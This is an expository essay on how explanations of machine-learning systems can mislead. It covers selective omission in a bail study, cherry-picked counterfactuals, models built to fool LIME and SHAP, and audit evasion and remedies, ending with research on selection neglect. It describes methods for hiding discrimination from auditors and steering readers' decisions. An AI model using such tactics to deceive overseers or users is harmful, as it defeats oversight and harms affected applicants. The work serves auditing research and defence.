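In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) also asked people which features they considered relevant, but used the answers to make a bad system look good. Their example was bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A program might help by predicting who will flee or commit another crime. The researchers showed 47 law students a list of 37 features from real bail records and asked which ones such a program should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the program to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

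The researchers then built a classifier that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. One of its rules labeled African American men who pay no rent as risky. The classifier was correct for 83% of defendants in a test set.

An algorithm then wrote three explanations of this classifier, each a short list of if-then rules that gave nearly the same predictions as the classifier. The researchers controlled which features each list could mention. One list, for example, labels people risky if they face a felony charge, have missed a court date and have at least one earlier arrest. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

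| What students saw | Race and gender mentioned | Jail and court record mentioned | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the welcome features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With 41 people in four groups, each percentage is based on about ten answers. The figures fit one student out of eleven for the classifier and eight out of nine for the most popular explanation. The true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 38% for the classifier and from 56% to 98% for the explanation. These ranges don't overlap, so the effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance.

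The researchers had told every student beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most students who saw a list without race and gender still trusted the system, and their written comments suggest that trust depended largely on whether the list included those two features.

### How perfect fidelity can hide a feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a fidelity of 100%, let alone 98.2%, does not guarantee that an explanation describes the classifier well. Their proof needs only two features, one that readers want the system to use (x₁) and one that they forbid (x₂).

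1. In the data, x₁ varies from case to case along a bell curve, and x₂ always has the same value as x₁.
2. The system B looks only at the forbidden feature: B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and B = 0 otherwise.
3. The explanation E mentions only the welcome feature: E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and E = 0 otherwise.
4. Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, E and B always agree, and fidelity is 100%.

The explanation correctly predicts every output in the data but names a feature that the system never uses. Fidelity can't reveal this because it compares only outputs, and only on cases like those in the data. Someone would have to run the system on a made-up case where the two features differ, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The system would then answer 0, while the explanation predicts 1.

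Real features seldom match perfectly, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. Call an explanation acceptable if it mentions the welcome features and omits the forbidden ones. The best acceptable explanation then disagrees with the system on at most this share of cases:

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here L is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature. ε_R is how often the system disagrees with the best substitute built without the forbidden features, and ε_A is the extra error from requiring an explanation of that substitute to be acceptable too. The bound holds because when two models disagree about a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. If the three quantities were 1%, 2% and 1%, an acceptable explanation with at least 94% fidelity would exist. ε_R is small when other features can stand in for the forbidden ones, as a postcode can for race.

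Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested a partial remedy. The six students who had not taken part in the main experiment could question the explanation tool, for example by asking how the system treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the system. That is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the real rules, but one more student trusting it would have doubled the share. All six had also taken part in the survey about which features a bail program should avoid, which may have prompted them to ask about race, and readers who don't suspect a problem may never ask the question that would reveal it.

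### A criterion for harmful selection

Both research teams favoured features that people consider relevant and played down the others. The film-review explanations reduced overreliance, but the bail explanation won approval for a system that informed readers rejected. The film-review filter left the irrelevant words visible in grey, while the bail explanation removed race and gender altogether. Readers could also check the AI's verdict on a film review against the text, whereas the law students had to judge a whole system from its description.

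A filter for relevance could do harm in that second task even if nobody meant to deceive. For example, it would hide the words "Posting" and "Host", which the newsgroup program relied on. Lai and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that explanations for people looking for faults in a model should instead emphasise the features those people would find abnormal.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader is trying to do. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues more generally that researchers can evaluate explanations objectively only if they first specify a purpose. If the purpose is to judge how often a system is right, a natural criterion is that selection misleads when it removes information that would change the reader's estimate.

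This criterion allows simplification and even some inaccuracy. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that scientists routinely use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in a theory or model, and that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. But Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations fall short as idealizations, and suggests how to improve them.

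The film reviews show that the criterion needs one amendment. A reader who sees that the AI counted "this" as evidence has a reason to doubt its answer, so playing the word down could change the reader's estimate. Yet readers made better decisions when the filter did so. What matters is whether the missing information would bring the estimate closer to the truth. Let r be the warranted level of confidence. Let c be the reader's confidence after the explanation, and c′ the same reader's confidence if the explanation had also included the omitted information. The omission misleads if

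|c − r| > |c′ − r|

and it leaves the reader overconfident if c is also greater than r.

The bar exam system fits this definition well. The dashboard gives its accuracy as 93.7%, but predicting success for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time. The system differs from that approach only in predicting failure for Black men. More than half of those predictions must be wrong, since changing them to success would raise the accuracy. A reader who applies the 93.7% figure to a prediction of failure is therefore at least 43 percentage points too confident. Showing the missing rule and pass rate would correct this error. The omission does little harm for predictions of success, which are right slightly more often than the system's average.

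That experiment also shows a gap in the criterion. Correll and colleagues hid the rule from everyone and varied only how much other information participants received. Those who saw the full dashboard agreed with the system 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who saw less, and their overreliance rate was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. They averaged 25.3 points on the trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for people who saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the system came from. The omission was the same in every group, so the extra details must have made the difference, even though each was true. The criterion should therefore also count an added item as misleading if readers' estimates would be more accurate without it.

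Sometimes the reader is missing background knowledge rather than one of the system's reasons. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people judge loan applications with help from a model that was biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university and was biased against women's colleges. In both cases the explanations showed how much each feature influenced the model, but they helped people notice the bias only when the model used gender directly. People who saw the university also had to know how closely it was linked to gender. When the researchers disclosed this link along with the model's overall bias, participants were more likely to call the model unfair.

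Noticing the bias did not always improve decisions. In the version that used gender directly, participants who saw explanations were more likely to recognise the bias but also approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions. A test that measures only what readers believe can therefore miss cases where an explanation makes their decisions worse.

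The bail experiment fits the criterion less well. The classifier was about 83% accurate whatever the students saw, and they weren't asked to estimate its accuracy. Many probably rejected it because they think a bail program should not use race, however accurate it is. Knowing that it uses race could also change an estimate of its reliability, for instance if its errors fall mainly on one group, but the experiment didn't measure this. Lakkaraju and Bastani use a broader definition, under which an explanation is misleading if it leads readers to trust an untrustworthy system. They determined whether the system was trustworthy by showing students its actual rules. This definition covers fairness as well as accuracy, so the experiment is strong evidence that selection can win unearned approval but weaker evidence that it makes people overestimate accuracy.

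### A doctor's simplification

A doctor who prescribes an anticoagulant might say that it thins the blood. This is false, because the drug slows clotting without making the blood any thinner. The statement also leaves out the chemistry, but knowing the chemistry would hardly change most patients' estimate of how likely the treatment is to work, so the simplification doesn't mislead them about its chances. If the scan was unclear, however, and the doctor is only fairly sure that the patient has a clot, it would be true but misleading to say only that the drug prevents clots from growing. Leaving out the doubt would make the patient too confident in the diagnosis.

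A rare side effect is harder to classify. Suppose a treatment causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, and a particular patient would be so alarmed to hear this that they would refuse the treatment, even though it is very likely to help them. Leaving out the risk is misleading under the original criterion, because the information would change the patient's estimate, but it may be harmless under the amended criterion, because the information would make that estimate less accurate.

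Few people would accept the chance that a patient will overestimate a rare risk as a reason not to mention it. The patient has a right to weigh the risk, and an explanation should do more than keep confidence accurate. Any explainer could also use the same argument to avoid mentioning a weakness. A company, for example, could claim that news of its system's failures would alarm users too much. A comparison of the explanation with and without the omitted fact should therefore assume that the fact is presented as clearly as possible, perhaps by stating that one patient in 10,000 has the reaction and 9,999 don't. If the patient can then judge the risk sensibly, the fear of alarming them doesn't justify leaving it out.

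Patients have evidence about a doctor beyond the doctor's explanation, such as a medical licence or another doctor's opinion. Someone trying a new AI system may have little besides its explanations, so the same omission can distort their judgment more.

Readers can't apply the criterion because they would need to know what the explainer left out and how often the system is right. Researchers can apply it by giving the omitted information to only some participants, but they need access to the system and to the cases the explainer left out.

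## Cherry-picking by an interested explainer, and whether an auditor can detect it

A bank that refuses someone a loan can usually choose among several true explanations of the decision. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compare ten counterfactual algorithms on one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Another changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, and another only the entry for other investments. One changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching algorithms, the bank could get any feature into the explanation and easily keep sex out.

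The algorithms all look for a small change that reverses the decision, but they produce different results because they measure smallness differently. *Sparsity* is the number of features that change, *proximity* is the distance between the original case and the altered one, and *plausibility* is how closely the altered case resembles real ones. Doubling an applicant's income changes only one feature, so it scores well on sparsity, but it may score badly on proximity.

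Methods that score feature importance have the same problem. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no single "ground truth" explanation exists for these methods to find. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Conflicts were also common in tests of six methods on four datasets.

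Even a single method can give different explanations of the same prediction. SHAP, which is about as widely used as LIME, divides the credit for a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one adds to different combinations of the others. For an applicant with 16 features, an exact calculation would cover 32,768 combinations per feature. Programs therefore sample these combinations at random and fill in the missing features from other people's records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same rejected loan applicant. The first run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three most important features. The second gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The model had made this prediction with high confidence, so a confident prediction does not guarantee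 a stable explanation.

This variety can be useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when a company's engineers look for faults in their own model, but it becomes a problem when the explainer's interests differ from the reader's. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that choosing which features to highlight gives decision makers "unchecked power". Goethals and colleagues describe several ways to use this power, and the explanations could be true in all of them. A lender could hide discrimination, or give easy advice to applicants it likes and nearly impossible advice to the rest. A recruiter could tell rejected applicants that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation.

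### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking in terms of a set of allowed explanations and a rule for ranking them. Let F be the set of models the provider considers and M the set of explanation methods. For a case x, the admissible explanations are

E(x) = { m(f, x) : f in F, m in M }

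A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so that every explanation has its own rank. An explanation is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

Many methods use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a *seed*. Hinns and colleagues treat each seed as a separate method, so running one program with ten seeds can add up to ten explanations to the set.

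In their example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Any one of five changes would have led to approval. The table ranks these changes twice, first by the number of features changed, with ties broken by order of listing, and then by distance.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
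| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Suppose the lender's rule is to report the explanation that changes the fewest features. The lender should then report e1, which would reveal that gender affects the decision. Instead it reports e3 and tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. This is true, but e3 ranks third under the rule, so the lender has cherry-picked.

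If an auditor asks how the lender chose e3, the lender can say that it minimises distance. The calculation rescales income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five options, and counts a change of gender or job as 1. It then takes the square root of the summed squares:

distance to e1 = √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

distance to e3 = √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

By this measure e3 comes first, and the lender appears to have followed its rule. Distance is a standard measure, and the auditor can't tell that the lender chose it after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues use the term *omittance* for this practice, in which the provider withholds part of the real procedure so that a cherry-picked explanation seems to fit the stated one. The margin is tiny, and e1 and e3 would have tied at 1.3 if the lender had added up the differences without squaring them. So a technical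 choice that few people would question can decide whether the applicant learns that her gender mattered.

Motive is not part of the definition, so a provider whose program returns the second-best explanation through carelessness has also cherry-picked. The definition also depends on which ranking rule counts as the real one. A lender could privately use a rule that ranks every explanation involving gender last. It would then always report its top-ranked explanation, which isn't cherry-picking under a literal reading of the definition. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the rule is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the results. They leave each field to decide what counts as sound.

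### What auditors can find

An auditor with full access has the provider's code, model, explanation methods, seeds and stated ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. Their hypothetical provider generated explanations with ten seeds for each person and secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance from the original case, the auditor could detect the cherry-picking because some reported explanations were farther from that case than others in the set.

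The provider was harder to catch when it claimed to minimise the number of features changed. Many explanations tie on that measure, so the provider could often avoid the sensitive features without changing more features overall. The auditor found that the reported explanation changed more features than necessary for eight of the first 100 people, but for none of the first ten. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. The 8% comes from a single run, so audits of other systems may need much larger samples.

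An auditor with partial access lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself, but might still check whether the reported explanations are suspiciously poor. Hinns and colleagues tested this idea with DiCE, a program that swaps in values from other people's records. It tries changing one feature at a time, then two, and so on, and stops at the first change that reverses the decision. The researchers varied the model's seed 50 times and the search's seed 50 times. They made every run on the same 500 people, both with and without a ban on changing sensitive features.

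In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations made under the ban changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because the program stops at the first solution it finds, and the ban may steer it away from useless changes. In the other 75 pairs, the explanations made under the ban changed as many features or more, so an auditor who could make many paired runs might well see a pattern. But an auditor who has only one reported set of explanations doesn't know how the unrestricted version would have scored. Switching between versions of DiCE affected the results even more than changing the seed.

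An auditor who sees only the explanations can almost never detect cherry-picking. If the provider could have used any model and any explanation method, any explanation could have come from some combination, and nobody can rule out that the provider withheld a better one. Hinns and colleagues describe an exception. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each feature. If its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, no such model could have produced them, and the bank's account must be false.

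These results concern whether a provider broke its own rule, which is harder to establish than whether the model uses gender. An auditor who can run the model can change only an applicant's gender and see whether the output changes. The census auditor could also have checked all ten explanations for each person for changes of sex, whatever ranking rule the provider claimed to use. With full access, an auditor may therefore be able to correct a reader's picture of the system even without being able to prove that the provider cherry-picked.

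### Reproducing an explanation

An auditor with full access can run the stated procedure again and check that it gives the same explanation. Hinns and colleagues argue that success does not rule out withheld alternatives:

1. Several models, methods, seeds and ranking rules would all be acceptable.
2. The provider can try many of them, look at the explanations and then state only the combination that gave the one it prefers.
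3. That combination will give the same explanation when the auditor runs it.
4. The auditor would get the same result if the provider had honestly tried only one combination.

Suppose nine seeds out of ten lead to an explanation that mentions gender. A provider that tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one that leaves gender out, which it can then publish. An auditor who reruns the published seed will get the same explanation whether or not the provider cherry-picked it, so by Bayes' rule the match leaves the odds of this kind of cherry-picking unchanged. The match does rule out an explanation that the provider made up.

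The argument assumes that the provider could try alternatives before stating its procedure, and that it left the auditor no record of them. It also assumes that the acceptable alternatives give different explanations. If a regulator had set the whole procedure in advance, or if every reasonable procedure gave the same answer, reproducing the explanation would be much better evidence of honesty. The work on disagreement suggests that reasonable procedures seldom all give the same answer, so most proposed remedies concentrate on setting the procedure in advance.

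### Manipulated models and invented explanations

A provider can also manipulate the model itself. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a provider can use this difference to build a model that discriminates in real cases but gives unbiased answers for the copies. They tested models that relied entirely on race or gender, using three datasets about crime and credit, and the explanations mostly pointed to harmless features. Someone who ran LIME honestly on such a model would unknowingly pass on a misleading explanation.

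Later work has found limits to what auditors can do about this. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that providers can hide unfairness from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model, even when the providers' predictions are public. It also reports that detection is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known method could solve every case in a reasonable time, though many cases may still be easy. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

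Explainers can also tune explanations to the people who read them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, first recorded how 272 people responded to AI recommendations and importance scores. Participants judged people's incomes, defendants' risk of reoffending, and whether texts were biased or toxic. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. Finally, they adjusted the scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The adjusted scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but were otherwise unconnected to the AI model.

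In tests with new participants, Li and Yin first tuned the scores to make people's decisions less fair, for example by steering them towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Compared with ordinary LIME or SHAP scores, the tuned scores significantly increased the gap between groups on one of two error measures in three of the four tasks, and the effect was marginally significant in the fourth, the toxicity task. Li and Yin then tuned the scores to steer people towards the answer most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity, where people who saw ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

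Whatever the aim of the tuning, participants rated the tuned explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones and trusted the AI about as much, so they could not have detected the tuning from these impressions. But Li and Yin invented the scores, so their experiment shows how far explanations can steer decisions when the explainer has almost complete freedom. A cherry-picker would probably have less influence, because they have to choose among explanations that a real method produced.

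### Fixing the rule in advance

Since cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. A provider would have to state its model, method, settings, seeds, ranking rule and tie-breaking rule before seeing any explanation. It should also state how long the program may search, in steps instead of seconds, because a faster computer can find a different answer in the same time. A lender that had committed to giving the explanation with the fewest changes would have had to give the loan applicant e1.

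The commitment helps less if the lender writes the rule. DiCE lets its user list the features an explanation may mention, so a lender could announce in advance that its explanations will never mention gender, and then keep its word. It could also privately test several rules on old cases and commit to the most flattering one. Goethals and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on which methods providers should use, with independent auditors to check them. Hinns and colleagues want each field, such as banking, to adopt a common standard. Until then, Goethals and colleagues would require providers to disclose their method and settings, which would at least make it harder to keep changing them.

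A single seed, even one fixed in advance, can give an unusual explanation by chance. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating one run of SHAP as a sample from many possible results. A standard could require several seeds and a report of how often each feature ranked first. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly recommends that if several equally good models disagree about a case, the provider should present the case as uncertain and not give a single unqualified explanation. The paper also warns that combining the models' explanations into one could hide the disagreement.

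A fixed rule can also leave out what the reader most needs. If a regulator had chosen distance as the measure, the lender would have reported e3 honestly, and the applicant would know no more about the role of gender than she did after the cherry-picking. A better rule might require the lender to add the highest-ranked explanation that involves gender, race or another protected feature. The applicant would then receive both e1 and e3. Wachter and colleagues similarly advise giving several diverse counterfactuals, though a longer list would take more effort to read.

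The provider also shouldn't know which cases the auditor will examine. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

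The same trick works in an audit that compares a model's approval rates for two groups. If the audit covers 200 people from each group and the gap is one percentage point too large, the provider can pass by changing two answers. An auditor may already know what the model tells ordinary users in k of the n cases. If the provider changes m answers and fails to recognise a known case with probability q, the chance of catching it is

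1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

An auditor who knows the correct answers to 20 of 400 cases, and whose provider can't tell which 20, would catch two changed answers only about 10% of the time but 40 changed answers 88% of the time. Godinot and colleagues make the provider answer a much larger set of cases and use a cryptographic technique that lets the auditor read some of the answers without the provider learning which ones. The provider then has to falsify far more answers to be confident of passing. Their audit tests decisions, but auditors could probably check explanations in a similar way.

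### Cryptographic proofs

Companies often refuse to publish their models, so customers can't check whether an explanation came from the stated procedure. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes this as a conflict between auditing duties and the protection of confidential models, and proposes zero-knowledge proofs to resolve it. Such a proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it.

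Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied the idea to LIME. Their system works in four steps:

1. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can read the contents, and the bank can't change them. The bank also fixes LIME's settings and commits itself to a secret random number.
2. The customer submits an application together with another random number.
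3. The bank combines the two numbers into a seed, makes a prediction, runs LIME and produces a proof that it did so correctly with the committed model.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

The joint seed prevents the bank from trying 20 seeds and publishing the best result, because the bank doesn't know the customer's number in advance. The proof also rules out invented scores like Li and Yin's. With standard LIME, producing a proof took the bank's computer at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took the customer's 0.12 seconds. But Yadav and colleagues used very small models, such as neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and sets of five or six decision trees. A similar system for a large language model would need vastly more computation. Even then, proving that the model wrote a certain rationale would not establish that the rationale was faithful.

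Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training a biased model whose explanations don't reveal the bias. The bank could commit to that model and then give a valid proof that LIME's explanations showed nothing wrong. They suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides the first such proof for XGBoost, a popular type of model built from many decision trees, and lists credit risk as one of its uses.

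A proof of training still leaves the training data open to manipulation. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, imagined a provider that knows the audit data beforehand and designs its training data to do well on it. Honest training on the designed data produced a model with over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. They propose testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. An auditor could do this by drawing fresh cases after the provider has committed to a model.

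Other gaps would remain even with honest data. The bank can still try different settings before it commits, unless someone else chooses them. LIME can also give an unfaithful picture of a model even when the bank runs it exactly as stated. And a proof covers how the bank computed the explanation, not whether the prediction is right, so a customer could receive a valid proof with a wrong decision.

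## Why readers do not allow for what is missing

Rules and proofs like these would matter less if readers allowed for whatever an explainer might have left out. The calculation is short. Suppose an AI system is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and a reader considers the two equally likely. The reader then sees five of its answers, all correct. If somebody drew those five at random, the odds that this is the better system become

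(0.9 / 0.6)⁵ = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

and the probability rises from 50% to about 88%.

Suppose instead that the provider tried the system on fifty cases and picked five successes to show. The better system would have about 45 successes and the worse one about 30, so either could easily supply five. The five answers are therefore almost no evidence of which system it is, and the probability that it is the better one should stay close to 50%. A reader who still answers 88% shows selection neglect, and will expect the system to be right about 87% of the time when the evidence supports only 75%.

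Five successes lose their value quickly as the provider gets more cases to choose from:

| Cases the provider tried | Chance of at least five successes, 90% system | Chance of at least five successes, 60% system | Probability that it is the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 8% | 88% |
| 6 | 89% | 23% | 79% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 83% | 55% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

A reader who suspects selection doesn't need to know exactly how many cases the provider tried, because five successes are nearly worthless as evidence even if the provider tried only ten. A list of reasons is also nearly worthless if a language model could have written an equally sensible list for almost any answer.

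### Hearing one side of a legal case

Providers rarely say how they chose what to show, so readers might overlook the selection only because nobody told them about it. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested people who knew about the selection. They gave 137 students six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students, who had read both sides' arguments and voted individually.

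In one case, a union representative named David Thornton sued a drugstore chain for false arrest. A manager had told him to stop talking to staff on the shop floor, and called the police when he refused. Thornton argued that the store had allowed such conversations for three years and only wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract allowed it to require that meetings take place during breaks.

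Everyone read a neutral summary of each case. For some cases, students in the main group then read one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them each time that the jurors had seen more than they had. The arguments added no facts to the summary, and a reader could easily have guessed what the other side would say. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both.

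Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. One-sided readers gave narrower ranges, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1 for people who read both sides, even though seeing only half the arguments should have made them less sure. The difference is small, about a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how much the ranges varied from person to person. If the ranges followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen one-sided reader would have given a narrower range than a randomly chosen two-sided reader only about 56% of the time.

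The result did recur, however, in another experiment where 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on video for nearly four minutes a side. People who saw one side gave slightly narrower ranges than people who saw both, averaging 7.9 votes against 8.6, so one-sided evidence slightly increased their confidence when it should have reduced it. It also shifted their predictions much more than it had in writing, with averages of 12.6 and 7.7 votes depending on which side they had heard.

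Readers who saw only one side were more confident than readers who saw both, but their predictions were no more accurate. In the written experiment, those who read only the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by an average of 22 percentage points. Those who read only the defendant's side missed by 18 points, the same as those who read both sides.

Brenner and colleagues think that people's confidence depends mainly on how coherent the information in front of them is. One lawyer's case is coherent, and a second lawyer's case conflicts with it. They cite Oskamp, whose participants became more confident but not more accurate as they received more information, most of which supported the same conclusion. Peterson and Pitz, by contrast, found that people predicting a baseball team's wins usually gave wider ranges after learning conflicting facts, such as good pitching and poor hitting.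 A rationale that contains only reasons for the system's answer is coherent in the same way as a single lawyer's case.

One-sided arguments swayed people most when both sides had persuasive and evenly matched arguments, although this pattern rests on only six cases. If it holds for AI systems, one-sided rationales will mislead people most on difficult questions, where more than one answer has a good case.

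The last experiment tested a simple remedy. All 149 students read one side of each of two cases, but before making their predictions, half rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Predictions differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side students had read, but by only 2.7 votes among those who were asked this question. The average rating of the unseen arguments was 2.8 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally strong. Students had a fairly good idea of the other side's strength, but most seem not to have thought about it until asked. The researchers report how the question changed predictions, but not whether it widened the ranges.

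In the same experiment, 60% of those who answered the question said that seeing both sides would make them more confident, and 25% said less confident. Most therefore knew in principle that missing arguments should lower confidence, although the ranges in the earlier experiments showed the opposite pattern.

### Information that does not come to mind

Arguments are hard to score, so it is hard to say exactly how far a reader who has seen only one side should adjust. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) used numbers instead. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed whichever of the other five agreed with that guess. If fewer than three agreed, it added others to make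 three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one round, the first number was 150. The computer then showed people who guessed "above 100" the numbers 110, 150 and 110. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was worth 70 on average, and the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A control group of 38 people saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and their average estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers themselves had an average estimate of 119.4.

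Enke measures neglect with a number χ, which places a person's estimate between the two benchmarks:

estimate = (1 − χ) × best estimate + χ × average of visible numbers + random error

A χ of 0 means full correction and a χ of 1 means complete neglect. The average participant's χ was about 0.47 in the round above and about 0.5 over all eight rounds, but very few participants consistently corrected partway. About half followed a reasonably stable rule, and 87% of those corrected either fully or not at all.

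People might fail to allow for hidden numbers because doing so is too hard or because the numbers never occur to them. Enke ran further experiments to separate these possibilities. In one, participants saw four of eight numbers, which the computer had chosen at random. The selection wasn't slanted, so they needed only to count each hidden number as 100, but many still averaged only the numbers they saw. In another, he made the visible numbers more awkward to add up, for example 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of four 130s. Every hidden number was 70 in both versions, so the hidden numbers were equally easy to allow for. Yet people neglected them more when the visible numbers were awkward, by 0.2 to 0.3 units of χ. The harder arithmetic apparently took up attention that people could have used to think about the hidden numbers.

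A reminder on the screen to consider the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half. Participants who first completed six practice tasks, with feedback on the true average each time, neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else.

Both experiments suggest that many people can allow for missing information once they think about it. Enke's participants improved after a simple reminder. Brenner and colleagues had reminded their students before every case, but the students corrected well only after they had to judge the other side's strength. A notice that an AI explanation is incomplete might therefore help less than asking readers to estimate what is missing.

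*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other players' results. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. A plausible reason is that skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the results others see are better than those of the average project.

These participants predicted votes, averaged numbers or chose investments rather than judging an AI system, so applying the results to AI explanations is an extrapolation. The closest evidence from an AI setting is the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues described earlier. In it, people without feedback followed a chatbot that argued for wrong answers at least as often as one that argued for right answers. They may have taken one-sided arguments at face value, although they may also have lacked the knowledge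 to judge them. There is also reason to expect AI users to correct for missing information less than the students did, because people know that a lawyer argues for one side, but a chatbot's rationale looks like a neutral account of its reasoning.

### Inferring bad news from silence

An economist might object that sensible readers don't need to see the missing information, because silence is itself a clue. Suppose five providers sell AI systems with accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Each can publish its figure or say nothing, but none can lie. The argument then runs in steps:

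1. If buyers assume that a silent provider's system is average, they expect 70%. The providers with 80% and 90% do better by publishing.
2. Buyers now know that the silent systems are the bottom three, whose average is 60%. The provider with 70% publishes too.
3. The remaining two average 55%, so the provider with 60% publishes.
4. Only the worst provider has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer its accuracy from its silence.

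In this account, providers disclose their figures without a law forcing them to, as long as publishing is cheap. Buyers must also be able to check the figures, know that every provider has one, and be suspicious enough to start the process.

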